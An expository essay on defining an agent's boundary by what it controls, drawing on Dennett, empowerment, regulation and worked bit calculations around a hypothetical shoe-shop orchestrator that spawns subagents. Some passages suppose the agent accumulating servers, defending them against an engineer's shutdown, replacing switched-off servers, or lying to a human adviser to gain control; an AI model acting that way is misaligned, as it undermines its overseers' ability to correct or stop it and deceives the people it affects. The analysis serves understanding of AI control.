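# Defining an Agent by What It Controls, and How Its Boundary Grows with Its Power

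## What it means to define an agent by what it controls

An agent is a system that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People and animals are agents, and many writers also count companies and some computer programs. An animal seems to end at its skin or shell, but companies, programs and ant colonies have no such covering, so deciding what belongs to one of them requires a rule. One possible rule is that an agent includes whatever it controls. Versions of this rule appear in philosophy, psychology and computer science, and all imply that an agent grows as it gains control of more things.

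Suppose a company starts one program on one computer to run an online shoe shop. In the first week the program reads orders, answers emails and changes prices. Then it rents a server to handle the traffic, and later a dozen more. By the third month it has started forty other programs of the same kind and tells them what to do. Some answer customers, some negotiate with suppliers, and a few have started helpers of their own. It is now hard to say where the agent ends, and the original program no longer seems to be all of it. If an engineer switches that program off, the other forty may go on trading, and if the engineer wipes the servers instead, the original program loses most of its ability to do the job.

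Real systems already look a lot like this. Engineers call the directing program an orchestrator and the programs under it subagents. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates each subagent on demand, choosing its instructions, background information, tools and underlying model. This orchestrator acts on the outside world only through its subagents. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents, a subagent is implemented as a kind of tool that contains an agent, and it can call further subagents. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) covers orchestrators that use their own reasoning to start new agents, within declared limits, for situations nobody foresaw at design time. The designers of such a system could not list all the agent's parts in advance.

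### Agent, environment, boundary and power

The environment is everything outside the agent, and the boundary is the division between the two. Moving the boundary therefore changes both the agent and its environment. For example, if the shoe-shop agent is defined to include its thirteen servers, those servers are no longer part of its environment.

An agent's power is how much it can control, whatever its goals. The shop agent has more power with forty subagents than it had alone, and this would be true whatever it sold.

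Computer scientists already include some control in the idea of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that every definition of AI agency it examines includes what it calls efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. An agent's efficacy depends partly on its capabilities and partly on the kind of environment it works in. The paper grades efficacy from systems that can only observe their environment to systems that approach full control of it. The top grade is odd if control also sets the agent's boundary. Each thing the agent came to control would become part of it, so an agent that controlled nearly everything around it would have almost no environment left.

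*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) applies this rule to machines, drawing the physical boundary between an agent and others by the sensors and actuators (motors, arms, anything that changes something) the agent controls. The paper also notes that growing can slow an agent down, because signals cannot travel faster than light and the distance between its main computing elements therefore limits how fast the whole agent can respond. A very spread-out agent could get around this by placing copies of itself, or other agents under its influence, in distant places beforehand to react locally. It would then be fairly hard to say whether the agent had grown or had started working with other agents.

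### Dennett's principle

Dennett (1989) gave the rule its most quotable form in *The Origins of Selves*. He asked how creatures with selves could have arisen from things without them, and his answer begins with self-preservation. A lump of granite has an edge but does nothing to maintain it, whereas a living thing works to keep itself going. It can't preserve the whole world, so it needs some division between what it protects and what it leaves alone. Even a hungry lobster does not eat itself, and Dennett counts this as a self of the most primitive sort.

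This leads to the principle "You are what you control and care for." Dennett called it a first approximation and said that every word of it needed refinement. It applies primarily to what he calls minimal selves, which need not think about themselves.

Defining an agent by what it controls raises a puzzle, because something must already be there to do the controlling before anyone can look for the things it controls. Dennett's reply is that a minimal self is an organisation that tends to distinguish, control and preserve some portions of the world. In a lobster, that organisation is neither a hidden part nor exactly the whole animal. A termite colony shows how loose such an organisation can be. No membrane surrounds it, its members are not in continuous contact, and no termite is in charge. Dennett describes even the queen as more a treasure to guard than a commander. The shoe-shop agent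 is an easier case because its control spread outwards from an original program. A swarm of programs with no orchestrator would be more like the termites.

Skin is a poor guide to the boundary even for animals. Dennett notes that the human body houses tapeworms, which are enemies, and gut bacteria, which people need to live. The boundary can also move. A hermit crab that carries another creature's discarded shell as shelter brings the shell inside its boundary. Dennett holds that this shell is as much inside as the one a snail grows, since the snail also takes its materials from its surroundings and only processes them first.

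Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, Dennett also puts a beaver's dam inside the beaver's boundary. One objection is that the beaver may maintain its dam, but it doesn't control the dam's shape as directly as it controls the position of its legs. Dennett answers that the beaver also controls its legs less directly than it controls the nerve signals that move them. If only the most direct control counted, the boundary would fall somewhere inside the legs, which nobody wants.

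This reply answers the objection as stated, since it shows that indirect control alone is not enough to put something outside the agent. The dam may still be outside, though, because legs differ from dams in other ways that might matter. A leg responds within a fraction of a second, the beaver can correct its movement halfway through, and normally no other animal can move it. The argument also applies to software. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* acts on the world only through subagents, so a rule that required direct control would exclude everything it uses to act.

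On Dennett's account, people's boundaries are also flexible, though in a more psychological way. People sometimes seem to expand to include their clothes, houses and cars, as when a keen motorist says "I" and means the car, but Dennett does not think they generally do. People also shrink, as when someone who regrets a remark insists that it wasn't really them talking. Dennett warns, "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." Goldstone (2019), in *Building Inner Tools*, sees both tendencies in recent thought, and contrasts the philosopher Andy Clark's view that tools become parts of a larger thinking system with arguments that in effect shrink the person, for instance to deny blame.

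A company could try this with the shoe shop. If subagent 17 sends a customer a fraudulent invoice, it would suit the company to have defined the agent as the original program only. Defining the agent by control gives some protection, since the company would have to show that the orchestrator had no control over subagent 17. The protection is weaker if the company also chooses what counts as control.

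### Possessions and the farmer's field

Psychologists had a version of the idea decades before Dennett. David McClelland suggested in 1951 that people come to see outside objects as part of themselves when they can control them as they control an arm or a leg. Russell Belk took this up in the 1988 article "Possessions and the extended self", which concluded that "we are what we have". According to *Belk's (1988) "Possessions and the extended self" Revisited*, Belk's extended self includes persons, places and group possessions as well as the things people buy. Belk also thought an object could become part of the self in ways other than control, such as when a person makes it or knows it well.

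This work only partly supports the control rule because it concerns what people regard as part of themselves. People can be wrong about that, and they can feel attached to things they don't control, such as a childhood home that strangers now own.

Cohen also sharply criticized the article in 1989, saying that the extended self lacked meaning, empirical identification and explanatory power. For example, Cohen asked when a farmer's land stops being something external that matters enormously to the farmer and becomes part of the farmer's self. *Belk's (1988) "Possessions and the extended self" Revisited* traces such complaints to Cohen's positivism (roughly, the view that a scientific concept needs an observable test) and reports that Belk's article is the most cited in its journal's history. But the number of citations doesn't settle when the land becomes part of the farmer, which anyone drawing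 a boundary needs to know.

The philosopher Ismael (2014), in *On Being Someone*, describes a similar problem that doesn't involve possessions. Ismael compares a person to a country with a government. In both, information from many parts is combined to make a decision for the whole, which then guides the parts. But it is unclear where the whole ends. A government controls its citizens to some extent, but it also affects much beyond them through weaker and weaker links, and any boundary drawn there is arbitrary or a matter of legislation. The same problem arises with inputs, because voters listen to friends and the news media, and there is no obvious place to stop counting sources. Ismael thinks the self is vague in the same way, and calls the vagueness tolerable.

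A fuzzy boundary is probably tolerable in a theory of what selves are, but less so for an engineer who must decide which programs to shut down. Ismael's comparison to countries may still help the engineer. A country's influence is fuzzy, but the country has borders because people drew them.

### The argument that agents grow with power

Put together, these ideas make a short argument:

1. An agent is whatever it controls.
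2. An agent's power is how much it controls.
3. So an agent that gains power becomes a larger agent.

Most of the objections so far are to step 1, which identifies an agent with what it controls. The objection about the beaver's dam is that control at a distance shouldn't count. Cohen's farm and Ismael's government both suggest that "whatever it controls" doesn't pick out anything definite. But that vagueness doesn't defeat the conclusion, because something without a sharp edge, such as a cloud, can still grow.

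Dennett's own principle is also in tension with step 1, because Dennett wrote "control *and care for*" and step 1 leaves out the caring. Suppose the shop agent rents a hundred servers every morning and abandons them every night. It controls them during the day but makes no effort to keep them, so on Dennett's wording they may never have been inside its boundary. If caring is required, an agent grows only when it also starts to preserve what it has gained control of.

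Another way to reject step 1 is to say that the agent is only the part that decides. Ismael notes that "self" can refer either to the whole organised system or to the point of view from which the system deliberates, and that people use it both ways. When a jury says "we", people take it to include every juror, but when an oil company acts, they tend to think of the corporate standpoint as the agent, partly because many of the employees don't identify with it. If the agent is the standpoint, new servers give it more to control without making it larger.

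Step 2 also has a weakness, because it equates power with the amount controlled. Power usually means what an agent *could* control, while step 1 seems to be about what it does control. The shop agent may have enough money to rent a thousand more servers, but those servers are not parts of it today. The argument only works if "control" means the same thing throughout, and a formal test of control would have to ensure this. Power can also grow through skill. A pianist who practises for a year gains power over the same ten fingers and the same piano, so if this counts as getting larger, "larger" can't simply mean having more parts.

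Someone who grants both premises might still hesitate at step 3, since it assumes that the same agent existed before and after. Perhaps the single program and the thirteen-server, forty-subagent enterprise are two different agents, and the second replaced the first. *Footnote on Agent-boundaries vs Personal-Identity* distinguishes the question of what makes someone the same person from that of where an agent's boundary lies, though it expects progress on boundaries to help with identity. The distinction seems right here, because the control rule gives a boundary in the first week and another in the third month but doesn't settle whether both belong to one agent.

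### Why the size of an agent matters

In Dennett's story, boundaries matter because living things preserve themselves, and they defend what falls inside the boundary. An agent that grows may therefore have more to defend. A shop agent that protected its servers the way a hermit crab holds on to its borrowed shell would resist an engineer who came to take one back, even though the engineer would see this as routine maintenance. The definition does not guarantee such behaviour, because an observer can count the servers as parts of the agent even if the agent does nothing to keep them. How the agent responds depends on how its makers built and trained it. But it could well end up defending the same things that the definition counts as part of it, since things an agent controls are usually useful to it.

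The other consequence is that people can become parts of an agent, because the rule isn't limited to programs like the shop agent's forty subagents. If the agent hired forty people by email and directed their work closely enough, they would count as parts of it too. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) shows how easily this happens with the example of a ship that steers by a map, where "ship" means the vessel together with its crew, instruments and computers. Someone or something uses incoming readings to plot the ship's position and choose a heading, and the crew carries out the order. To keep the example simple, Ismael supposes that the crew members are automatons who follow commands without understanding them.

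That simplification is harmless in a paper about how minds are organised. Real sailors know roughly where the ship is going, may refuse an order, and go home after the voyage to lives the captain doesn't run. The three-step argument leaves out the same facts because it depends only on how much control there is. By that argument, a sufficiently powerful employer, general or computer program is a large agent with other people among its parts.

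## Choosing a test of control

"Control" means something different when people say that a captain controls a ship, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and a good speaker controls a crowd. Anyone who draws an agent's boundary by what it controls therefore needs a control test, a rule for deciding whether, and how strongly, an agent controls a given thing. At least six candidates exist. Most were invented for other purposes, such as training computer programs or explaining how animals survive, so they naturally disagree.

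To see where the tests disagree, we can ask which of five things each test puts inside an ordinary adult's boundary: their arm, their heartbeat, their shadow, a light switch, and an employee who does whatever they ask. Most people would put the arm and the heartbeat inside and the other three outside. The heartbeat and the shadow are the hardest cases, because the heart is part of the person but doesn't beat at their command, while the shadow follows their every movement but isn't part of them.

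### Changing something at will

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, gives the strictest rule. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, regardless of how much the agent knows. A person can, for example, know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

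Applying the rule means asking, for each variable, whether the agent can set it to any value it likes. Hardly any variable passes. Sutton and Barto put a robot's motors, joints and sensors in the environment, along with a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. All five objects are therefore outside, including the arm, which can be tired, trapped or numb. Only the part that chooses remains inside. The only outside things likely to pass are unusual cases, such as a text file that only the agent can edit.

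This is close to the boundary that Dennett thought nobody wanted, somewhere inside the beaver's legs. Sutton and Barto want it because they are setting up a learning problem and need to separate the choices cleanly from everything the choices act on. They put the calculation of the reward outside the agent even when it physically happens inside the robot, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

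The rule also gives different answers for different tasks. One of the book's exercises asks where to draw the line for someone driving a car. The driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, the forces the tyres put on the road, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto write that, in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary. So an engineer has to decide which of the shoe-shop agent's outputs count as its actions before using the rule to find where the agent ends. If "start a subagent" is an action and the platform always complies, the agent has absolute control over starting one, but not over what the subagent then writes to a customer.

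### Moving on cue

Another test relies on timing. Psychological research on babies suggests that they learn the usual delay between trying to move and seeing movement, and treat whatever moves with that delay as their own body. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, gave a robot arm the same ability. The procedure has four steps:

1. The arm, with six coloured markers on it, makes 500 random movements over about 45 minutes while a camera records when each marker starts to move.
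2. The program collects the delays between commands and movements and averages those around the most common value. This came to about 1.03 seconds, because the arm's controller was slow.
3. For each marker, the program counts the movements that begin within 25% of that delay, which means roughly 0.78 to 1.29 seconds after a command.
4. It divides this count by the number of commands to get a "necessity index", and by the number of times the marker moved to get a "sufficiency index". If both are above 0.75, the program labels the marker "self".

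The markers near the shoulder failed at first because many commands moved only the elbow or wrist. Stoytchev fixed this by calculating the necessity index separately for each combination of joints and requiring a marker to pass for at least one combination. The program then labelled all twelve markers correctly when the video also showed a second arm moving independently, and again when the extra six markers were stuck to the wall. It also did so when the second arm copied the first one 0.66 seconds later. But when the program had to learn its delay with the copying arm in view, it got 1.36 seconds, which is between the delays of the two arms.

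Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, used probabilities instead of a fixed time window. Their humanoid robot Nico compared three explanations for every object it saw: that the object was inanimate, that Nico's own motors were moving it, or that someone else was. The score for "self" is a product over time,

$$\prod_t P(M_t \mid \Phi_t),$$

where $M_t$ records whether the object moved at time $t$ and $\Phi_t$ whether Nico's motors were running. After watching its own arm for four minutes, with no one labelling anything, Nico had learned to expect visible motion 73% of the time when its motors ran and 11% when they didn't. For inanimate objects the figure was 2%. The program starts by treating "inanimate" as eight times as likely as "self", but a single camera frame in which object and motors move together reverses that (0.1 × 0.73 against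 0.8 × 0.02). In all 20 trials, Nico labelled its mirror image "self" and labelled the experimenter, who sat, drank water and juggled, "animate other".

This succeeds as self-recognition but draws the boundary in the wrong place, since a reflection isn't part of a robot. Stoytchev's program likewise labelled five of six markers on a live television picture of the arm "self", and missed the sixth only because its colour blended into the wall on the screen. A shadow would also pass, because it moves with the robot. People can make a related error in the rubber hand illusion, which Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*. When people see a rubber hand being touched while their real hand, hidden from view, is touched in the same way, they come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, even though they have no control over it. Better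 engineering can remove some of these errors. *Yielding Self-Perception in Robots Through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2017) describes a method that tells real objects from visual artefacts.

A timing test also excludes too much. The heart beats without any command, so its sufficiency index is low. Nico could classify only its arm, because its vision ignored anything that had stayed still since the start. The test excludes the obedient employee, because one request takes ten minutes and the next takes a day. The light switch is a borderline case. Most arm movements don't touch it, but if "press the switch" counts as a separate command and nobody else uses the switch, both indexes could be near 1.

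The shop agent's subagents take varying times to finish their work, so a test with a fixed delay would miss them. *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) describes a looser procedure that could detect them. An agent tries each of its actions, including doing nothing, and learns which variables change as a result. It finds the limits of its control where something else is changing the variables. In a small test, household devices learned this way to darken a room by closing windows and turning off lights. The procedure would still count the shadow as part of the agent.

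### Empowerment

Both of these tests give a yes or a no, and anyone claiming that an agent has grown would also like an amount. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measured control as if it were a communication channel. Imagine an agent that sends messages to its own later self using the world as the wire. It picks a sequence of actions, waits, and then reads its sensors. The more the sensors reveal about which sequence it picked, the more control it has. Its empowerment is the most information it could send this way:

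$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state of the sensors $n$ steps later. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences.

A working light switch carries 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes and see which one it got. The figure drops to about 0.53 bits if the light ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, and to zero if that happens half the time. Flipping the switch with a different finger adds nothing if the agent can observe only the light.

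That last condition matters because, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, a neurosurgeon may see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the result doesn't have that control on their measure. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) accordingly describe empowerment as measuring both control and the ability to sense it. Klyubin and colleagues' experiments show how this limits an agent's size. They simulated an agent on a grid whose sensor had 16 possible readings, so it could register at most 4 bits. Near a signal source, the best set of movements reached 4 bits, but at the more distant starting points it reached only 2.81. With longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits everywhere they tested, and even longer jumps could not have raised that. By this measure, a shop agent that rents a hundred servers and can't see what they do has not grown at all, and it could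 grow just by installing better monitoring. An outside observer can avoid this by replacing the sensor reading in the formula with another variable that the actions affect, such as the servers' logs.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. This seemed to be a problem for the argument that agents grow with power, but later versions of the formula help. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) compares three versions. In the 2005 version, the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Capdepuy (2011) lets the agent react along the way and counts only the influence of actions on later observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) then lets the measurement start and stop at any time and takes the maximum over any chosen set of agents. The formula gives potential control if that set contains all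 possible agents, and actual influence if it contains only the actual agent. The argument works with either, as long as it uses the same one throughout.

Potential control is a safer choice than actual influence for drawing boundaries. Abel and colleagues note that a fully deterministic environment has no influence on an agent by their measure, because nothing in it could have gone differently. Their definitions treat agent and environment alike, so a deterministic agent has no influence on its environment either. An orchestrator that always gave the same orders in the same circumstances would therefore score zero, even over subagents that obeyed it exactly.

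Abel and colleagues also proved that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, which is how much the environment responds to the agent. So nobody can control something that ignores them, and an employer's control over an employee equals the employee's responsiveness to the employer. But employees also influence their employers, who react to what their staff tell them. If any influence above zero put a thing inside the agent, each would be part of the other. The test therefore needs either a threshold or a comparison of how much each side influences the other.

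The other result is that, over the same stretch of time, an agent's empowerment and plasticity cannot add up to more than a fixed cap, which depends on how many actions and observations are available and for how long. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light flickers at random, so the mouse gets the most new information. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. Similarly, an agent that completely controlled its surroundings would learn nothing from them for as long as that control lasted.

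An agent's empowerment can also increase without the agent gaining any new parts. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, found that in a small simulated world, greater skill raised an agent's median empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. In the same simulations, treating an outside schedule as the agent's choice gave 1 bit of control, while the correct model gave 0. Similarly, a street lamp that comes on at eight every evening would seem to be under a person's control if it were wrongly listed among that person's actions. Calculating empowerment requires a correct list of the agent's actions and observations, which is already a rough boundary, so empowerment can extend a boundary but can't establish the first one.

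### Holding something steady

On the regulation test, an agent controls a variable if it holds the variable at a target despite disturbances. A thermostat does this when it keeps a room at 20 degrees while the weather changes. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby studied this kind of control in the 1950s. Checking for it requires some interference, such as opening a window. If the heating comes on and the temperature recovers, the temperature is under control. Observation alone is not enough, because the temperature would also stay constant in a room where nothing disturbed it.

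Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how much an agent can hold steady. Suppose the shop's servers can fail in twelve ways and the agent has three possible responses. Suppose also that no single response leads to the same result for two different failures. Each result can then turn up at most once per response, so three responses can bring about the wanted result for at most three of the twelve failures. The shop will end up in at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different conditions, however cleverly the agent picks. To reach the same good condition every time, it would need twelve responses. In terms of information,

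$$H(\text{outcomes}) \ge H(\text{disturbances}) - H(\text{responses}),$$

where $H$ measures variety in bits. An agent that wants to keep more things steady in a more varied world has to add responses, and renting servers or starting subagents are ways of doing so.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea beyond engineering. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. According to the paper, control requires requisite variety, the ability to set and reset goals, subsystems whose goals line up well enough, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The paper also notes that control can disappear without anyone else gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence loses some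 control over its cases, but no AI system gains that control. So one agent's boundary can shrink without another's growing.

Their account also gives grounds for denying that an agent includes everything it controls. They distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them, and allow the two to be identical, overlap or have no parts in common. Someone who accepts that distinction can say that the shop agent controls its servers without counting them as part of it.

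Regulation works well for the two awkward cases, the heartbeat and the shadow. The body keeps the heart's rate within limits, so the heartbeat is inside the boundary if the agent is the whole body. The shadow is outside, because nobody can stop it lengthening at dusk. But regulation puts the warm room inside the thermostat's boundary, which seems wrong, and it is hard to apply to things that people control without a target, such as a painter's brush. The light switch counts only if the person puts it back whenever someone else changes it. The employer may never need to correct the obedient employee, so the test gives no answer there until something goes wrong, perhaps when the employee falls ill or a rival gives them different instructions.

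### The reach of goals

In 2019 the biologist Michael Levin proposed comparing selves by how far their goals extend. In his account, a self's boundary encloses the events in space and time that the self can measure, model and try to affect. Levin calls this region the cognitive light cone, after the physics diagrams that show which events a flash of light could reach. Its size depends on how far away and how far ahead the self's goals lie. A bacterium follows the sugar around it over a short time. A dog may care about the whole neighbourhood but has no plans for the next town next year. Some people work for things that will happen after they die.

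Levin's approach applies to systems as different as cells and people, and it allows boundaries to move. Cells in a body share electrical signals and together pursue goals that no single cell could have, such as building an organ of the right size. On Levin's account of cancer, a cell that drops out of this network returns to pursuing single-cell goals and treats the rest of the body as its environment.

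The word "try" is a problem for a boundary defined by control, because it makes the light cone depend on an agent's goals. Someone who writes letters every day to end a distant war has a huge light cone and almost no control over the war. A careless billionaire may change thousands of lives without having any goals about them. The cone grows with memory and foresight as well as power, so an agent that starts planning ten years ahead instead of one gets larger without gaining any resources. The cone also covers what an agent cares about rather than what the agent is made of. If two neighbours want to save the same park, both their cones include it, but the park isn't part of either neighbour.

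### Adding care

Dennett's "control and care for" adds to any of these tests the condition that the agent must also work to preserve the thing. The natural check is to threaten or damage the thing and see whether the agent uses any of its resources to protect or repair it. Tsiokos's simulations suggest that control and preservation are worth measuring separately. Switching on repair turned a pattern that fell apart into a stable object, whereas empowerment tracked what the agent could do to its surroundings.

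Requiring care excludes a person's shadow, because nobody takes any trouble to keep one. It also gives some strange results. A smoker's neglected teeth would be outside the smoker, and a toddler, whom parents both control and care for, would be inside the parents. Employees would be part of an employer who works hard to keep good staff, but not of one who treats staff as replaceable, which is the reverse of what most people would expect from a considerate employer.

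### Five objects, six tests

The results below are for a person on a sunny day, over about an hour, with an employee who has worked for them for a while. The last row combines care with empowerment, so anything the person can noticeably affect is a candidate.

| Test | Arm | Heartbeat | Shadow | Light switch | Obedient employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing at will | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
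| Timing | In | Out | In | Out, unless pressing it is a separate command and nobody else uses it | Out |
| Empowerment | Many bits | A few bits, through exercise or rest | Many bits | 1 bit | Many bits |
| Regulation | In | In, for the body as a whole | Out | In only if the person undoes others' changes | In only if the employer corrects mistakes |
| Reach of goals | In | In, for someone who looks after their heart | Out, except for a shadow puppeteer | In | In |
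| Control plus care | In | In | Out | In at home, out in a hotel | In if the employer tries to keep them |

The regulation test and the control-plus-care test come closest to ordinary opinion on the first three objects. The employee is harder to classify, because the two tests that firmly exclude the employee do so for reasons unrelated to being a person. The changing-at-will test excludes employees because they might refuse, and the timing test excludes them because they are slow. An employee with an earpiece who carried out each order after exactly the same delay would pass the timing test. So if people should never count as parts of other agents, the reason has to come from something other than a control test.

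### Matching the test to the job

Sutton and Barto's rule suits the design of learning programs, because training needs a fixed division between choices and consequences, and calling the robot's arm "environment" does little harm. It is a poor rule for deciding responsibility, because a company could use it to put every subagent, server and invoice outside its agent.

A timing test suits a robot that has to find its own body, especially if the body changes. Stoytchev suggests that a robot could use it to keep track of a replaced hand, or to notice whether a broken module is still attached. The test works without prior knowledge of what the body looks like, and in most workshops this advantage outweighs the problem with mirrors.

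Empowerment is the strongest candidate for testing the claim that agents grow with power. It measures an arm, a server and a subagent on the same scale, and it can register both gains and losses. However, someone has to specify the actions, the observations and the time span, and choose how many bits are enough. Levin's light cone is better for comparing ambitions than for listing parts. It may be useful as a warning, because an agent with goals that extend well beyond its present control has a reason to seek more control.

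An engineer who has to shut down the shoe-shop agent would probably want two tests. Empowerment, calculated from server logs rather than from what the agent can see, would help find everything that could carry out the orchestrator's instructions. Regulation would help predict resistance. The engineer could switch off one spare server, and if a replacement appeared within a minute, the agent would be holding its number of servers at a target. Switching servers off one at a time would then not work.

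## Calculating how the boundary grows: a worked example

The control rule alone doesn't give the amount by which an agent has grown or name the things that are now inside it. A small calculation can do both. The example here is invented, including every error rate in it, and it reduces empowerment, the measure of control in bits, to its simplest case. The shoe-shop agent sends each thing around it one of two commands, such as "on" or "off", choosing between them at random with equal chances. Someone then checks which state the thing ended up in. Each thing has an error rate $e$, the share of rounds in which it ends up in the wrong state, and the agent's control over it is

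$$C = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

$H(e)$ is the binary entropy. Here it measures how uncertain an observer is, after seeing the result, about which command the agent sent.

The formula goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory. Shannon imagined a line that transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong, and identifying them would take 81 bits a second, so the line carries 919 bits a second, not 990. If the output has nothing to do with the input, half the symbols still come out right by luck, but the line carries no information. A measure of how often a server obeys the agent needs the same correction, because a server the agent can't reach will still be in the commanded state half the time by chance.

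### Who is inside

The fourth thing in the example is Rosa, a freelance buyer who asks the agent whether to order boots or sandals and follows its suggestion 75% of the time. Since $H(0.25) = 0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.415 = 0.81$, the agent has $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits of control over her choice.

| Thing | Does as commanded | Control in bits | Inside, if the threshold is 0.5 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
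| The agent's own process | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Its cloud account | 99% | 0.92 | Yes |
| A subagent | 95% | 0.71 | Yes |
| Rosa | 75% | 0.19 | No |
| A stranger's server | 50%, by luck | 0 | No |

A threshold of 0.5 bits corresponds to about 89% obedience. A small increase in obedience near 100% adds more bits than a larger one near 50%. Going from 90% to 100% adds 0.47 bits, while going from 50% to 75% adds only 0.19.

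The formula also treats reliable disobedience as control. A teenager who always does the opposite of what they are told has an error rate of 1, and $H(1)$ is 0, so a parent who knows this has a full bit of control. That seems right, since the parent can get either result by asking for the other one. But this means bits don't measure whether an agent gets what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that someone could rewire a system so that every goal a person pursued led to the wrong outcome, and an observer would still learn just as much about the goal from the outcome.

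### Rosa becomes part of the agent

If Rosa starts following the advice 95% of the time, the agent's control over her rises from 0.19 to 0.71 bits, the same as its control over the subagent. She is then inside the boundary, even though she may live in another country and has signed nothing. The result is the same whether the advice improved, Rosa grew too tired to check it, or the agent started lying to her about the alternatives.

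It is hard to say how many real people resemble Rosa, because the usual figures on advice don't measure error rates. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% reported that they had followed its advice, which looks like Rosa's starting point, but so did 59.5% of a control group that had talked about hobbies. These figures also don't show what people would have done if the chatbot had recommended the opposite, which we would need to know to calculate an error rate.

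Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured behaviour instead. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to another participant or to nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The chatbot also seems to have adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37. An adviser who comes round to the other person's view will often agree with them, so simply counting agreements would attribute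 control to the adviser when the other person had influenced the adviser.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) is closer to the two-command set-up, because the advice differed between participants. It reports on 400 South Korean employees who revised their pension investments after an AI model gave them either aggressive or conservative advice. The advice changed how much risk they took, but the typical person who revised made only about half the recommended change. The model therefore had some control, but far less than it would need to bring Rosa inside the boundary, which requires her to comply almost completely.

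### What moves the answer

The formula doesn't determine the 0.5-bit threshold. At a threshold of 0.15 bits, Rosa is inside the boundary even before she changes her habits. At 0.8 the subagent falls outside it, and at 0.95 the cloud account does too, leaving only the agent's own process. Someone who wants to include Rosa or exclude the subagent can do so by choosing the threshold.

The time span matters as much. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count capacity over a whole period of interaction rather than for each step. Counted that way, three separate pieces of advice give the agent 0.57 bits of control over Rosa even at 75%, so she would be outside the agent on Monday but inside it over the whole week. With a fixed threshold and a long enough period, everything the agent influences at all ends up inside. A shopper who follows its suggestions 55% of the time gives it 0.007 bits per suggestion,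 and passes the 0.5-bit threshold after 70 suggestions. Anyone who uses a longer period should therefore raise the threshold in proportion or count bits per command.

Repeating a command instead makes errors rarer, as Shannon noted for messages. If the agent gives Rosa the same advice on five days and only the majority of her choices matters, she ends up on the advised side 90% of the time, which corresponds to 0.52 bits. This works only if her lapses are independent of each other. If she ignores the advice because she thinks sandals won't sell, hearing it four more times probably won't help.

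Simulations also show that the time span can change which of two agents looks more powerful. Tsiokos compared two versions of a small world in which an agent had 1.05 bits of control over one step. Over two steps, it had 1.66 bits in one version and 1.12 in the other, because in one version the effect of a move depended on when the agent made it, so moving left then right had a different result from moving right then left. Looking too far ahead can remove differences. In a maze of 100 squares, Klyubin and colleagues found that an agent with five moves had between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment depending on where it started, equivalent to 11 to 46 reachable squares. With 100 moves, it could reach every square from anywhere, so its empowerment would be 6.64 bits at every starting point.

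Control can also fade over time. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether language models keep to their instructions during long conversations. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 kept doing what its instructions required, but its compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Suppose a subagent behaved like this when the shop agent told it either to mention a discount or not to mention it. It would make errors only when told not to mention the discount, so $1 - H(e)$ no longer applies, but the control is still the uncertainty about what the subagent will do minus the uncertainty that remains once the command is known. This gives 0.53 bits at turn 5, 0.19 at turn 16 and 0.11 at turn 25. The subagent would start just inside the boundary and leave it during the conversation.

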